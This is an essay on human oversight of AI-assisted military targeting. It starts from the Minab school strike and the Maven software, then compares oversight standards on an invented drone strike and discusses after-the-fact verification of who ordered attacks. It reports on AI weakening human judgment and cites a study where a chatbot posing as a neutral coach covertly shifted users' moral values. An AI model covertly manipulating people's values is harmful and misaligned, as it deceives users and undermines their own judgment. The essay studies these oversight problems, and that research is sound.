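One of the targets on the first day was a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157 people killed, the vast majority of them children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. A UN fact-finding mission said in September it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible and that the strike was a war crime (Geo News, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026).

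By late October the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, which should explain what part the software played. Advisers to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had told staff that it would stay unpublished until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. What is known about the inquiry comes from officials talking to journalists.

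The accounts agree that the intelligence was old. In September, the Chinese broadcaster CCTV summarised American reporting that satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at the command running the campaign relied too heavily on Maven, and some expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which builds Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it.

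If that is right, these staff took the software's silence as a sign that somebody or something had checked.

Three sources gave CNN a nearly opposite account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said the Pentagon's target-development platform did carry repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". The two accounts may concern different software or different people, but they call for different remedies. A new alert would help staff who had expected one, but would do little for officials who were already dismissing alerts.

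Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In the same article, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, which is compatible with Bloomberg's report. Earlier sources had blamed people rather than AI, but Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* noted that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new images. It was unclear whether anyone had asked for that comparison.

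Human approval adds little if the approver sees only the information that produced the mistake. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that the first image and intelligence a targeter receives are "just the start". Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions. On either view, the useful check was a fresh look at the building, which was possible before the strike and didn't require knowing how Maven worked.

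### Errors that supervisors prevent

These cases are all known because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often supervision works. Suppose software makes 20 wrong proposals in a campaign and reviewers stop 15. The public may learn of five bad strikes. It would learn of the same five if the software had made only five wrong proposals and reviewers had stopped none. Distinguishing these situations requires a record of which proposals reviewers refused and why. The record should also include the sound proposals they refused, because those mistakes don't cause bad strikes that would reveal them.

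Armed forces seldom release such records. The public version of the Flight 655 inquiry omits most of the rules of engagement, and the Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war against Iran. For Lavender and Minab, outsiders can only compare accounts from people who may want to protect a colleague, a commander or a product.

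Even senior officials' first accounts can be badly wrong. Crowe initially announced that Flight 655 had been diving and was outside its normal corridor. Fogarty's inquiry established that it had been climbing and was inside the corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported. Investigators could correct the account because the ship had recorded its own data on tape. Without those tapes, they would have relied mainly on the testimony of a crew who sincerely remembered a diving fighter.

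The crew of the Sides correctly decided that an unknown aircraft was not hostile and turned their attention elsewhere. Correct decisions like this are rarely documented, and this one was investigated only because the Vincennes shot down the aircraft, which was Flight 655 to Dubai.

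## One strike judged by each standard

Records of real attacks leave out too many facts for us to compare the standards reliably, so we use an invented attack, where we can set every fact and then change one at a time.

Suppose an army is fighting around a town. Its software analyses radio traffic and drone video and proposes a strike on a two-storey house that it labels an enemy command post. A trained officer has two minutes to approve or refuse. The target file shows bursts of radio traffic, two military vehicles that stopped outside at dawn, and a child's bicycle in the yard. A family may be sheltering in the cellar, or it may have fled and left the bicycle behind. If the officer approves, an armed drone will take four minutes to reach the house. It will send back video on the way, and the officer can call it off by radio.

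The commander has set limits beforehand. The software may propose only houses that a drone has watched for 24 hours without seeing a civilian, and the armed drone can strike only the house the officer approves.

The army has also run trials on 100 similar cases for which military lawyers had agreed on the right answer. Officers working alone, with two minutes per case, got 80 right. The software, which advises for or against each strike, got 70 right. When the two disagreed, officers switched to the software's answer half the time, whether it was right or wrong, so they got 75 right when using the software.

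### The verdicts with two minutes

People who want a human decision on each attack would disagree about this one. The officer is considering a single house, knows why the software proposed it and must take a positive step to attack it, which roughly fits what Article 36 first asked for. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) is stricter and requires the commander to be able to tell fighters from civilians "without relying on machine assessment", or hold fire. Nobody can go through the raw radio recordings in two minutes, so under that rule the officer has to refuse. Amoroso and Tamburrini would also rule out the strike, because they don't let an officer merely approve the software's choice of target in a town with civilians.

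The American standard is easier to meet. A person selects the target, so the weapon counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. The officer is trained, can refuse, and can still stop the drone in flight.

Whether the strike meets the tracking condition depends on whether the officer, the software and the drone would together hold fire if the family were there and strike if it were not. Nothing in the file helps tell the two situations apart, since the bicycle would be in the yard either way. The drone's video might help if somebody came to a window, so it is doubtful that the strike meets this condition. It more likely meets the tracing condition, provided the officer's training covered how often the software is wrong.

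The limits probably meet Wood's standard. A day of watching compensates for the software's inability to tell a command post from a home that soldiers visit. It would miss a family that has stayed in its cellar since the shelling began, but Wood accepts that some risk of this kind will remain.

The software fails the improvement standard because it lowers the officers' score from 80 to 75. Nobody could tell this from the strike alone, since an officer who decided correctly about this house might have done so because of the software or despite it.

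### Changing one fact at a time

| Standard | Two minutes | Ten seconds | Advice right in 90 cases of 100 | No link after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision on the attack | Disputed | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| Appropriate judgment | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Operator oversight | Yes | Yes, on paper | Yes | Only until launch |
| Tracking | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| Tracing | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
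| Limits set in advance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improvement | No (80 to 75) | Yes (60 to 65) | Yes (80 to 85) | No (80 to 75) |

In ten seconds, the officer can read the label and press a button. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) repeats reports of officers who approved targets in as little as twenty seconds, twice what this officer has, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. The officer could approve at once and keep studying the file during the four-minute flight. But then the strike would go ahead even if the officer was still unsure when the drone arrived, and Sharkey objects to that default.

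The shorter deadline also weakens tracing. Devitt describes a "cooked" apple, a sane and well-meaning soldier whose reduced role in a decision system leaves them without the awareness or the power to act well. She does not hold such soldiers responsible. Responsibility would have to move to whoever set the ten-second deadline, if that person understood its effects.

Yet the result on the improvement standard changes from fail to pass. Suppose officers working alone for ten seconds get only 60 cases right. The software is now better than they are, and its help raises their score to 65. That is still far below the 80 they got right alone with two minutes. If the army cut the time because the software let it fight faster, the fair comparison is with those 80, and the result is still a fail.

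More accurate advice lets the software pass the improvement test without any such trick. It doesn't settle whether the tracking condition is met, because the ten remaining errors could all be houses where families are hiding. Oversight may also get harder, since an officer who seldom sees bad advice has less reason to look for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on cases with known errors and making sure that overriding the system doesn't hurt their careers. The second recommendation matters in an army that rates officers by how many targets they process.

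Without a link, nobody can react if children come out for the bicycle while the drone is in the air. The limits still hold, mainly because the flight is short. Sari's argument that nobody can fully verify a target when activating an autonomous weapon has little force here, because the officer picked the house before launch. It would apply if the drone were searching the town for command vehicles. The improvement score doesn't change, because officers lack the link both with the software and without it, so comparing the two doesn't measure what they have lost.

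### Intervening and deciding well

Article 36 describes control as the way human judgement enters a machine's workings. Operator oversight concerns whether that judgement can take effect, and the improvement standard concerns how good it is, so a system can meet one without meeting the other.

| | People decide better | People decide worse |
|---|---|---|
| **They can intervene** | The officer has two minutes and a full veto, and the software is right in 90 cases of 100. The score rises from 80 to 85. | The officer has the same time and the same veto, but the software is right in only 70. The score falls from 80 to 75. |
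| **They cannot intervene after launch** | Planning software shows the commander that people queue for bread beside the house from six o'clock. The commander moves the attack to four and sends a missile that nobody can recall. | Planning software fills in a wide search area. A hurried commander accepts it and sends a munition with no link to hunt for vehicles there. |

The case in the top right cell is awkward for people who rely on a veto, and it is realistic. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer, even though the diagnosis was still theirs to make.

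Moral judgement may be open to the same influence. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people a series of moral dilemmas. Some first heard answers from people on a video call who were working for the researchers, and others heard a synthetic voice that they took for an AI. In 12 of the 18 dilemmas, these answers went against common moral norms. The researchers concluded that an AI that added a sentence or two of justification swayed people about as much as the human majority did, and more than an AI that only gave answers. This is hard to reconcile with the British laptop experiment, where good reasons added little. The measure of conformity is also confusing. The researchers scored how far people's answers lay from a control group's and counted a smaller distance as more conformity, when one would expect the reverse.

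The bottom left cell relies on what van Diggelen and colleagues call prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises. This gives people more time to think than realtime control does, but their information is older by the time the weapon strikes. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore suggest making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping the link for late corrections.

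Some definitions of oversight narrow the gap between the two standards but don't close it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) counts human oversight as effective only if it makes harm rarer and less severe, allowing for the risks that human intervention adds. A veto that nobody uses well would fail this test. But the test compares the software alone with the software plus an officer, whereas the improvement standard compares the officer alone with the officer plus software.

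The same result can therefore pass one test and fail the other. In the original case, the officer and the software together get 75 right. That beats the 70 the software gets alone, so the oversight is effective, but it falls short of the 80 the officer gets alone, so the software has made the officer's decisions worse. If the software gets 90 right, the pair gets 85. The software then improves the officer's decisions, but the oversight is ineffective because the pair does worse than the software alone.

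To pass both tests, officers must be able to tell good advice from bad. Otherwise, their joint score with the software lies between the two separate scores. If they accepted 80% of the right corrections and 20% of the wrong ones, even the original software would raise their score from 80 to about 86, assuming their mistakes and the software's are unrelated. An army that had to pass both tests would need displays and training that help officers see when the software is wrong.

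### Measuring improvement without agreeing on ethics

People can apply part of the improvement test without agreeing on ethics. For example, they can check whether officers knew that a family was in the cellar, or whether officers refused to bomb a working hospital.

For harder cases, testers could judge the reasoning instead of the verdict. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), an evaluation of language models as moral assistants, people rated on a four-point scale whether a specific rule followed from a stated moral value. A rater can do this without sharing the value. An officer who claims to put children first but ignores the bicycle would score badly. The weakness of this test is that an officer who cares nothing for the family would score well if their reasoning was consistent with that indifference.

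Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest asking team members in hindsight whether they found the team's decisions ethically appropriate. This lets the users' own values set the standard, but the software may have changed those values. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports such changes after conversations with a chatbot that was instructed to act as a neutral ethics coach while nudging people's ratings of an immoral event in a set direction without telling them, largely through questions and comparisons. An officer with such an adviser might approve of a strike afterwards only because the adviser had changed the officer's values. Testers would do better to record officers' values before they first use the software, or to have officers who never used it judge the decisions.

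Until people agree on how much risk to a family a strike on a command post justifies, no test can score officers' answers to that question, which is arguably the most important one. But an army doesn't need a score for every case. If software makes officers worse at the cases on which nearly everyone agrees, that is reason enough to reject it, whatever it does to the rest. The standard is therefore more convincing as a way to catch bad software than as proof that an army decides ethically.

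### Better decisions that nobody answers for

Suppose the more accurate software spares many families, but one strike still kills a family. Engineers wrote the program that labelled the house, staff officers chose how certain the program had to be, and the officer who approved the strike could not check the program or that choice. This is a responsibility gap, which GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, attributes to spreading responsibility across commanders, operators, programmers and manufacturers.

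Someone who cares most about outcomes would say that the decisions are still better, because the families who survived are alive whether or not a court can convict anyone for the one that died. On this view, refusing the software so that there would always be someone to put on trial would mean accepting more deaths.

The best counterargument is that accountability also prevents deaths, because people who expect to be held responsible for a threshold keep checking it after testing ends. Relatives of the dead are also owed an explanation, which a good average result does not provide.

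An army seldom has to choose between accuracy and accountability, because it can make someone answerable for the deadline and the threshold without making the software less accurate. But that person must have had real influence. Blaming an officer who had only ten seconds would make that officer a scapegoat, and the commander who set the deadline is the better person to question. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* recommends that states specify who exercises judgment, where and when.

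### What an inspector could check

No treaty on autonomous weapons exists, so there are no treaty inspectors. For now, compliance rests mainly on states' own legal reviews of their weapons, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* points out.

Internal checks have gaps too. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026) traced a hypothetical targeting program through the Pentagon's procedure for buying software. It found extensive guidance on responsible AI, but no fixed step for checking that meaningful human oversight was technically possible before the program moved from planning to execution.

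Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, nuclear inspectors could tell types of missile apart by measuring neutrons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that AI offers no comparable measurement that experts everywhere would accept. The same drone can attack under remote control or by itself, depending on its software. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, concludes that checking in advance which it will do is practically impossible, because armed forces would not let outsiders read the code and could load a different version soon after an inspection.

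Altmann would check afterwards instead, using a scheme he first sketched with Gubrud:

1. The army records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and who the operator and commander were. The weapon separately records when it fired.
2. Devices of a known, open design compute a hash of each record. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single bit, and nobody can reconstruct the record from it.
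3. Inspectors collect the codes and their times, while the army keeps the records.
4. Months later, when the details no longer matter to the fighting, inspectors ask for the records of some attacks, which they choose at random or because something looked suspicious. If a record still produces the same code, nobody has altered it.

For the strike on the house in the town, such records could prove that a person ordered it before the drone fired, and whether the file had been on the screen for two minutes or nine seconds. Nine seconds would be strong evidence against serious judgment, while two minutes would be only weak evidence for it, since the officer might have spent them on something else. Altmann accepts that ways of cheating still need systematic study. Drones that destroy themselves when they strike would also have to send their data back just before the attack, which a drone without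 a link cannot do.

If a state refuses to cooperate, outsiders have to rely on clues. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, lists reactions too fast for a person, swarms too large for any plausible number of operators, and wreckage that lacks the means to receive commands. None is conclusive by itself. A mass of drones, for example, may be following routes that people programmed. Such clues can help show that nobody was in control, but they would not show whether an officer approved the strike on the house without thinking.

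Limits are easier to check, and flight records can show whether a drone stayed within them. But a range test applies only to the system as it was when tested. Article 36 points out that connecting an armed drone to a separate computer that gives it targets creates a new system, which reviewers should assess as a whole.

The improvement standard is the hardest to inspect. An army could choose easy cases for its trials, or give officers ten seconds both with and without the software, and report a gain. Inspectors could bring their own cases and set their own deadlines, but few armies would let outsiders learn how often their officers are wrong. Research from Uppsala University (2026) found that the most durable verification regimes arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to know about it. A rival's secret swarm might create that kind of fear,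 but the quality of the rival's ethical decisions seems unlikely to.

### Replacing oversight or adding to it

The case for replacing oversight is strongest when the software gets 90 cases right, because the officer's interventions reduce that to 85. The army might save more families by moving people from the approval desk to the watch and extending it from 24 hours to 48. Constant approval is also tiring. When van Diggelen and colleagues had eight soldiers work with a dog-shaped robot in virtual reality, several said that human control was important, but that it shouldn't add to their workload by making them approve many of the robot's activities.

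Some of the soldiers also said they felt less in control when they didn't know what the robot was doing out of their sight. That points to the main argument for keeping oversight, which is that a trial score covers only the kinds of case the testers thought of. If children run into the yard when the drone is a minute away, an officer with a video feed and a radio link can help them, but better planning cannot. An army would also find it easier to exaggerate an improvement than to fake a working link in front of an inspector. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) draws on earlier work by Boardman and Butcher to argue that systems need both meaningful and effective human control, and warns that focusing on performance alone may erode meaningful control.

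For this strike, it is better to add the improvement standard to oversight than to replace oversight with it, because the link already exists and using it has little downside during a four-minute flight. Replacement makes more sense for a gun as fast as Phalanx. But oversight alone would not have been enough in the town. An army that required only oversight would have fielded the original software, because its officers still had their veto while their score fell from 80 to 75.
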